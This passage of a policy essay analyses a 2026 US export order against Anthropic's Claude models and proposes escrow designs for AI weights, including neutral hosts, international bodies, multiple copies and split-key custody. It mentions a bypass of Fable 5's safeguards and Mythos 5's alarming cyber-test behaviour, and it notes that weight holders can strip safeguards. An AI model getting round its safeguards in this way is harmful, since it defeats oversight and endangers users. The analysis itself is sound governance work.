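The June letter covered exports from the United States, transfers between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. If Anthropic had wanted to deposit the weights of Mythos 5 with an escrow holder in Zurich, for release to Switzerland and Sweden if they lost access, the arrangement could have involved all three.

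| Step | Category in export law | Licence needed under the June letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends the weights to Zurich | Export | Yes |
| The holder keeps weights that arrived before the order | None | No |
| The holder gives them to a Swiss ministry | Transfer within a country | Yes |
| The holder sends them to Sweden | Re-export | Yes |
| A holder in New York gives them to a Swedish official there | Deemed export | Yes |
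| The holder runs the model in Zurich for users in Sweden | Disputed | Yes on Commerce's reading in June, no on its earlier guidance |

After 12 June, Anthropic would have needed Commerce's permission to make the deposit. An earlier deposit would have stayed in Zurich. By cutting off Switzerland and Sweden, the order would have triggered the deposit's release, but it would also have forbidden that release.

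Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic, so a Swiss holder might have argued that it did not have to comply. Commerce could have responded by writing to the holder directly. Whether the holder obeyed would then have depended on Swiss law and on how much business it did in the United States, as with Clearstream and the Iranian money.

Publishing the weights would have worked better legally, because the export rules exempt software that is already in wide circulation. A sealed deposit would probably not qualify for that exemption, since its purpose is to keep the weights out of circulation until the release.

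### Why Anthropic negotiated

The New York Fed complied with the freeze on Afghanistan's reserves by doing nothing, whereas Anthropic had to switch its models off to comply with the export order. Anthropic could have defied the order by leaving them running, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their cloud services and would have had to risk penalties too. The threat of penalties was enough to secure compliance.

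Anthropic objected publicly, arguing that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost all new releases across the industry. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power that same month, with protection against political favouritism.

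Anthropic had been willing to sue the same administration over the Pentagon's blacklisting. The government had ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge temporarily blocked the measures early in the case. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that she ruled them illegal and baseless in August, while a narrower case continued in Washington.

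Anthropic probably had less to gain from suing over the export order than over the blacklisting. It called the order a misunderstanding, and talks restored access in 18 days, whereas the final ruling on the blacklisting took about six months. The talks left the government's legal theory untested in court. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

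The shutdown also hurt Americans, unlike most freezes of foreign reserves. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Commerce to explain its legal authority and criteria, as Rep. Sam Liccardo's office announced in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Foreign customers benefited from this pressure but had no influence themselves. If Anthropic learns to check nationality reliably, it could comply with a future order by cutting off only foreigners, and fewer people in Washington would have a reason to object.

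### What customers could claim

In 1986 the Libyan bank could sue Bankers Trust because Bankers Trust owed it a fixed sum. Anthropic's foreign customers had bought only a service, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that these customers lost it without any contractual remedy. Spencer Fane's lawyers say that contracts for such services usually give credits for short outages and may allow customers to leave after very long ones. An 18-day suspension fell between the two. The lawyers advise customers to negotiate for notice, lower fees and help switching to another model. Such terms would reduce a customer's losses, but they could not make Anthropic supply a model the government had told it to withhold.

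The only reported lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada. Legion sued the government on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Legion also argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Anthropic did not join the case. Legion dropped it after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion.

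### How dependent states reacted

The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". French President Emmanuel Macron said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thought such reactions misread the order. He considered the order either a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

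He is probably right about the motive, since the order affected American users too and the government had a specific security concern. But a hospital or ministry that depends on a model loses it whatever the motive. Kessler did little to reassure other countries when he told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for assessing models and of proportionate remedies for the problems officials find. A more predictable process would make another sudden worldwide shutdown less likely, but the United States would still decide who got access.

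In August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski recommended that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access with the countries that produce the best models. They also compared AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because assurances of access are never fully credible. This comparison weakens their recommendation, at least if the guarantee is only a political promise. A guarantee from the developer would be even less reliable, since Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers in June and could not.

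They therefore advise states to combine guarantees with other measures, including open models and computing capacity shared with neighbours. Open models are a useful but weaker substitute. In a British and American government test in July, the open model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Many of the best open models are also Chinese, and China could stop its developers from releasing future ones.

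Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want medium-sized economies to build advanced models together. Each country would contribute computing power, energy, researchers or data, and new training methods would let data centres in several countries train the same model. Members would have guaranteed access and a say in how the developers trained and tested the model. That say matters to them because Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly in cyber tests in July, and access alone would not have prevented that.

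The main obstacle is scale. Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and nobody has yet shown that the newest methods for splitting training between sites work for the largest models. The partners would also have to store the finished weights, and unless every member kept a copy it could run, the government of the country hosting the weights could cut off the others.

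## How escrowed AI weights differ from frozen reserves, and what escrow designs follow

Weights are easier to protect from a host government than money is, because they can be copied. States that train an AI model together can each keep a full copy of the weights, which is impossible with a pooled reserve of €200 billion. But a deposited model goes out of date and needs costly machines to run, and nobody can take it back from a recipient who should not have had it.

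Open models reduce the need for escrow but don't remove it. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, countries that can use open models may still want assured access to the best AI for a few exceptional capabilities.

### A file that anyone can copy

A dollar balance is an entry that only a custodian can change, whereas model weights are a file. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single disk drive. If an escrow holder in Zurich kept such a drive, one employee could hand it to a Swedish diplomat without help from any bank in New York. A freeze on weights is therefore easier to defy than a freeze on money, although the penalties could be just as heavy.

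Copying also helps a state that plans ahead. A copy that reaches Stockholm before an export order stays there, much like gold that a central bank has brought home. The developer keeps the original and can still sell access to it, so depositing weights doesn't tie up an asset as depositing money does.

Developers who put weights in escrow have more to fear than states that keep reserves abroad, because a holder could copy or use the weights in secret. Russia would see the money missing if Belgium took €1 billion from its account at Euroclear, but a developer might not notice if a host's intelligence service copied a model, because the original file would still be there. The holder should therefore store only encrypted weights, and someone else should keep the key. Encryption protects weights in storage but not in use, because computers have to decrypt them to run the model, as Gekker, Steratore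 and colleagues point out in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). A holder that runs the model for recipients therefore takes on more risk than one that only stores it.

Storing weights securely is already difficult. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five security levels for weights, the top two of which are meant to protect against determined states. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company yet met even the third level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out requirements for the fifth, would keep weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, with no network connection between enclaves. Large transfers would travel on encrypted physical media. An escrow holder would need this kind of security, and the attackers might include its own host government.

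Encryption also creates a problem for recipients, who can't see what they are getting. Euros are interchangeable, but a developer could deposit a weaker model than it promised, or a file of random numbers. In a trial described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the UK's AI safety institute tested an Anthropic model on biology questions inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even its operator should not be able to read. The institute never saw the weights or Anthropic the questions, and each could approve or refuse every computation. The test took less than two hours once the model and questions were in place. An escrow holder could use the same method to check a deposited model by comparing its answers with those of the developer's public service.

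### How quickly a deposit ages

AI weights lose value much faster than frozen reserves. Inflation has eroded Libya's frozen cash since 2011, but it is still worth tens of billions of dollars. A model from 2011 would be worthless today, and even one from 2024 would be far behind. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated cyberattack as the best model from 18 months earlier.

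The gap between open and closed models gives a rough estimate of how long an escrowed deposit keeps its advantage. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that gap holds, a state that loses access on the day the developer updates the deposit could download an equally capable open model four to seven months later. If the deposit is already three months old, its advantage lasts only one to four months. The order that cuts off access would probably also forbid further updates, so the deposit would start to age at once.

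The estimate covers only cyber capabilities, and the gap may be wider for other capabilities. China could also stop its developers from releasing open models, which would make an old deposit more valuable. Even so, an escrow mainly gives a state time to switch to another model. A few months could matter a great deal to a cybersecurity agency under attack, but they would not make the state independent.

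The developer's government would have less reason to object to releasing an older model, so it might agree to a deposit that always stayed six months behind the newest version. By the July estimate, though, such a deposit would be little better than the models anyone could download for free.

### What a recipient needs besides the file

Iran could spend its $2.87 billion as soon as the money arrived in 1981, but a state that receives weights can't use them without chips, electricity, software and people who can run the model. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, writes that donated hardware "achieves nothing without power, connectivity, and engineers to run it". A state given only weights would also have to find the hardware.

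The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A state that rented its chips from an American cloud company could receive the weights and still have nowhere to run them. It would have to buy its own machines before the crisis, and could run open models on them in the meantime. It would also want more than one site. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

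Running a commercial model this way is technically possible. In *One year on*, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026), who both work for Microsoft, describe Microsoft products that let customers run AI models on their own machines with no outside connection. They don't say whether the most advanced closed models are available this way.

A recipient of weights could also get more than it had lost. Whoever holds the weights can leave out any safeguard that runs as separate software, and may be able to train away the rest. A ministry that had subscribed to Claude Fable 5 might therefore get something close to the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. The developer's government would see releasing the weights as a much bigger step than restoring a subscription.

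### Releases that nobody can undo

A bank that pays the wrong party can sue to recover the money, and if that fails, it can compensate the owner with other money. Once a ministry has decrypted a model, no court can make sure it has deleted every copy. This suits the recipient, because a later government in Washington cannot take the model away. But it also gives the developer and its government a strong reason to insist on a strict release trigger.

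The June 2026 export order shows how difficult such a trigger would be to write. If Fable 5's weights had been in escrow for release after ten days without access, recipients would have received permanent copies nine days before service resumed. A 30-day trigger would have avoided that but left foreign hospitals and ministries without protection during the shutdown.

The order was also a response to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and releasing the weights would have let recipients remove those safeguards entirely. A trigger based only on lost access would release the weights after a safety recall as well as after political pressure.

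The parties could instead allow release only if the developer's home government has cut off foreign users while letting its own organisations continue. For Mythos 5, that condition would have been met on 26 June, when approved American organisations regained access and NATO did not. The test is imperfect because a government may have good reason to restore access to its own power companies first, and it could prevent a release by briefly cutting off everyone. But an outside arbitrator could check the facts quickly, as Algeria did when it certified that the hostages had left Iran.

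### Tying a model to particular machines

Developers might accept escrow more readily if recipients could run the weights but not copy them. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to do this. One is to encrypt the weights so that only a verified secure enclave can open them. Another uses tiny physical differences between chips to make the weights work properly only on the matching chip. The most drastic is to build the weights permanently into a chip's transistors. The model would then resemble gold, since a state could lock it in its own vault and nobody could easily duplicate it. But nobody could update it, which is a serious drawback because models become outdated within months.

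*Tessera* (2026) describes a version of the first method for small devices. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key, then encrypts that key so that only one device, using a private key fused into its chip, can decrypt it. When a program tries to load the model, the enclave checks that the program is the approved one and passes the model's key to a part of the chip that the main processor cannot read.

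The recipient of escrowed weights could run them only on machines the developer had approved beforehand. If one of those machines failed, the developer would have to prepare a new key for its replacement, which an export order could forbid. Stronger hardware protection for the developer therefore makes the recipient more dependent on the developer after the release.

The protection may also be weaker than it sounds. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that existing AI chips might not withstand well-resourced states. In an escrow, a state would have the machines in its own building. Industry and government experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues still ranked secure enclaves for AI and tamper-resistant modules for weights among the top ten priorities in AI security.

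### Escrow as a pledge

The most detailed published discussion of escrow between states over AI is Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint*, which considers having the United States hand over money or computing resources that it would lose if it used powerful AI to threaten another state's survival. That deposit would deter a breach, whereas a deposit of weights would help the victim cope with one. Patell and Guest identify three difficulties, which look rather different for weights.

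The first question is when the United States should get its deposit back, since it could wait until then to break its promise. The most promising proposed answer is to keep American AI chips in another country indefinitely. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them. A developer that deposits weights doesn't need them back, because it still has the original. Keeping chips abroad would still be useful, because chips already in a friendly country could run the weights after a release.

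They also find it hard to say how large the deposit should be, because a sum that seems enormous today might look trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. For weights, the equivalent question is how recent and capable the deposited model must be. Regular updates would settle it, but only while the developer was willing and allowed to supply them.

Finally, the United States might take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack on another state. For weight escrow this would be the wrong response, because the attacker would have its own copy and the recipient would lose the only spare. Keeping several copies would be a better precaution.

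### One neutral host

The simplest design is to deposit the weights with a single institution in a neutral country. Microsoft has already done something similar with ordinary software. In April 2025 it promised to store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court required the company to suspend its services. It also promised to fight any government order to stop its European cloud operations. A year later, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel reported that the promise to fight such orders was legally binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

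Microsoft's announcement covers code but not the weights of the most advanced AI models. Its promise to sue protects customers less than it seems to, because an order normally stays in force while judges consider it. The partners' right to use code already in Switzerland offers more protection, although the US government could try to stop Microsoft from helping the partners.

Weights held in escrow in Switzerland would have had a reasonable chance of surviving the June 2026 order, because the United States acted alone and Switzerland does not usually follow purely American sanctions. The greater danger would have been American pressure on the holder, like the pressure on Clearstream over Iran's money. A public archive or university with little American business would be harder to pressure than a bank or a cloud company.

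If the EU and the United States cut off a state together, Switzerland might well join them, as it did within four days in 2022. The parties would also struggle to agree on a host. The US government would probably allow a deposit only in a country it trusted, and that country would be more likely to do what the US government asked in a crisis.

### An international body

An international organisation with treaty immunities could hold the weights instead. The host government would then have no legal power to seize them or forbid their release. But the organisation itself could still refuse to release them, much as the Bank for International Settlements refused Russia's central bank in 2022.

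The voting rule would therefore decide most cases. Belfield discusses three rules for a joint AI project led by the United States: unanimity, a simple majority, and votes weighted by financial contribution. He expects the United States to reject all three and insist on making the main decisions itself, because each rule could lead to deadlock or let other members outvote it. If it had the same control over an escrow body, it could block a release that its own order had triggered.

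One hostile trustee can block a payment from the Afghan fund in Geneva. Members of an escrow body could avoid this by making release the default. If an independent panel found that the trigger had occurred, the body would have to hand over the weights unless, say, three-quarters of the members objected within a week. The risk is that the panel makes a mistake and the members fail to correct it in time. The host government could not stop the release either, just as Britain found it could not stop the transfer of Czechoslovak gold in 1939.

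### Copies in several countries

If a state divides its reserves equally among three countries and one government freezes the money it holds, the state loses access to a third of its reserves. With AI weights, each country can hold a complete copy, so the state loses access only if all three governments block it.

As with reserves, storing weights in several countries helps little if their governments act together. Each extra copy is also another target for thieves. If each site had a 2 per cent chance of losing readable weights to thieves during the escrow, the chance of a theft from at least one of three sites would be almost 6 per cent.

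Belfield proposes a version of this design with no release trigger. Licensed companies or agencies in each participating country would receive the weights of a jointly trained model, and could adapt the model and offer it to local users. He compares this to a plant that enriches uranium and sends the fuel to power stations abroad, subject to inspection. Inspectors of the AI model would check that nobody copied it or trained it to do dangerous things.

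The comparison with nuclear fuel understates both the benefit and the risk. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a supplier can eventually shut it down by stopping deliveries, but a model keeps working after the updates stop. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but they could never be certain that a file had not been copied. The participating states would have much more secure access than under an escrow, and the US government would have to trust them much more from the start. Andersson Lipcsey favours a partnership that would guarantee its members access to models they had developed themselves, so they would not have to ask Washington for the weights.

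### Splitting the key

In the fourth design, recipients hold encrypted copies from the beginning, and several custodians each hold a share of the key. The usual way to split the key, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two.

Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random parabola that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 2x + x². It gives each of the five custodians one point on the parabola, at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where the values are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three custodians can work out the parabola from their points and read off the 7. Two custodians learn nothing, because their points fit a parabola for every possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that the shares give no hint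 of the key's size.

With key splitting, the encrypted weights are already in the recipient's country, so a host government has to stop custodians from sending only their short shares of the key. A typical key has 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, so a custodian could read a share out over the telephone. The recipient doesn't need a clearing bank, a courier or a fast connection. A custodian can still easily obey a freeze by withholding its share, and the US Commerce Department might treat handing over a share as part of an export.

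*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) discusses "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training and an outside body must approve any release. Several parties might have to approve it jointly. The chips would need redesigning, and the paper cites an estimate of one to five years of research. Model locking is meant to make release difficult, but an escrow should make it hard to block. A key shared among custodians can serve either aim, depending on how many of them must agree.

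A split-key escrow needs less new technology than model locking, because the developer can encrypt a finished model on ordinary computers. But every update requires a new file for each recipient and should come with a new key. Custodians also need to know that the developer gave them genuine shares of the key, and they can use cryptographic methods to check this without revealing the key.

### An illustration with five custodians

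The following figures are invented to show how the design works. Five custodians in different countries hold shares, and any three can rebuild the key. In a crisis, each host government has a 10 per cent chance of blocking its custodian, independently of the others. The release fails if governments block three or more:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81 per cent
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045 per cent
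- All five: 0.1⁵ = 0.001 per cent

The total is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single custodian.

If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the governments act together and block all five custodians, the chance of failure rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 per cent. The second term is the earlier risk, which still applies in the other 95 per cent of crises. Adding more custodians from the same group of allies would hardly help, because the 5 per cent risk of joint action would remain.

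The threshold of three also protects against a release that should not happen. Thieves, corrupt employees or an impatient government would need three shares to open the model early. If each custodian had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly giving up its share, again independently, the model would leak in about 0.9 per cent of cases. Raising the threshold reduces this risk but makes a rightful release easier to block:

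| Shares needed | Release fails, independent blocks only | Release fails, with a 5% chance of joint action | Wrongful early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 44% | 0.001% |

A developer might demand a threshold of four, because nobody can undo an early release. The recipient would then face a 12.7 per cent chance of failure, only slightly below the 14.5 per cent for a single custodian with the same risk of joint action. Early releases can also have a common cause. If all five custodians used the same software, a single flaw could expose every share.

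With a threshold of three, the parties could choose custodians so that no group of allied states hosted more than two. Blocking a release would take three custodians, as would releasing the weights, so no group could do either alone. But the custodians would have to come from at least three such groups, and the US government might refuse to let institutions in countries it distrusts hold shares.

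### How the designs compare

Suppose that the developer made the deposit before the crisis and the recipient has the machines to run the model. The designs would probably fare as follows:

| Design | If the United States acts alone, as in June 2026 | If many governments act together, as against Russia in 2022 | How readable weights could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral host | Works if the holder can withstand American pressure | Fails if the host joins | Theft or secret copying at one site |
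| International body | Works if the United States has no veto | Fails if enough members join | A wrong decision that the host cannot stop |
| Full copies in several countries | Works if one host allows the release | Works only if one host stays out | Theft at any one site |
| Encrypted copies with the key split, three of five | Works if three custodians can cooperate | Works only if three custodians stay out | Three custodians or one shared flaw |

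Full copies are the hardest to block but also the easiest to steal. The split key balances these risks best, particularly against an order from one government. The custodians never hold anything they could use on their own, and it is the only design in which the recipient has the file before the crisis but can't read it.

All four designs need permission from the developer's government, at least if it controls exports of the model. So far the US government has shown no interest in giving up any control. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, asked for guarantees of future access to advanced American chips and AI models while in Washington to sign the EU up to Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western AI supply chain. He returned without even an informal one.

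Reiners thinks European fears of a deliberate cut-off are exaggerated, but he argues that the United States should offer guarantees in its own interest. Without them, European customers may turn to cheaper Chinese models that the United States cannot switch off. An escrow would be a stronger guarantee than a political promise, but it would reduce the leverage that Reiners thinks the administration wants to keep.

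Permission to deposit the weights would not be enough. In a split-key escrow, the recipients would first import the encrypted file and later receive the key shares. The US government could license both steps, then withdraw permission for the second once a crisis began. The recipients would still have the file, and each custodian outside the United States would have to decide whether to obey and withhold its key share.
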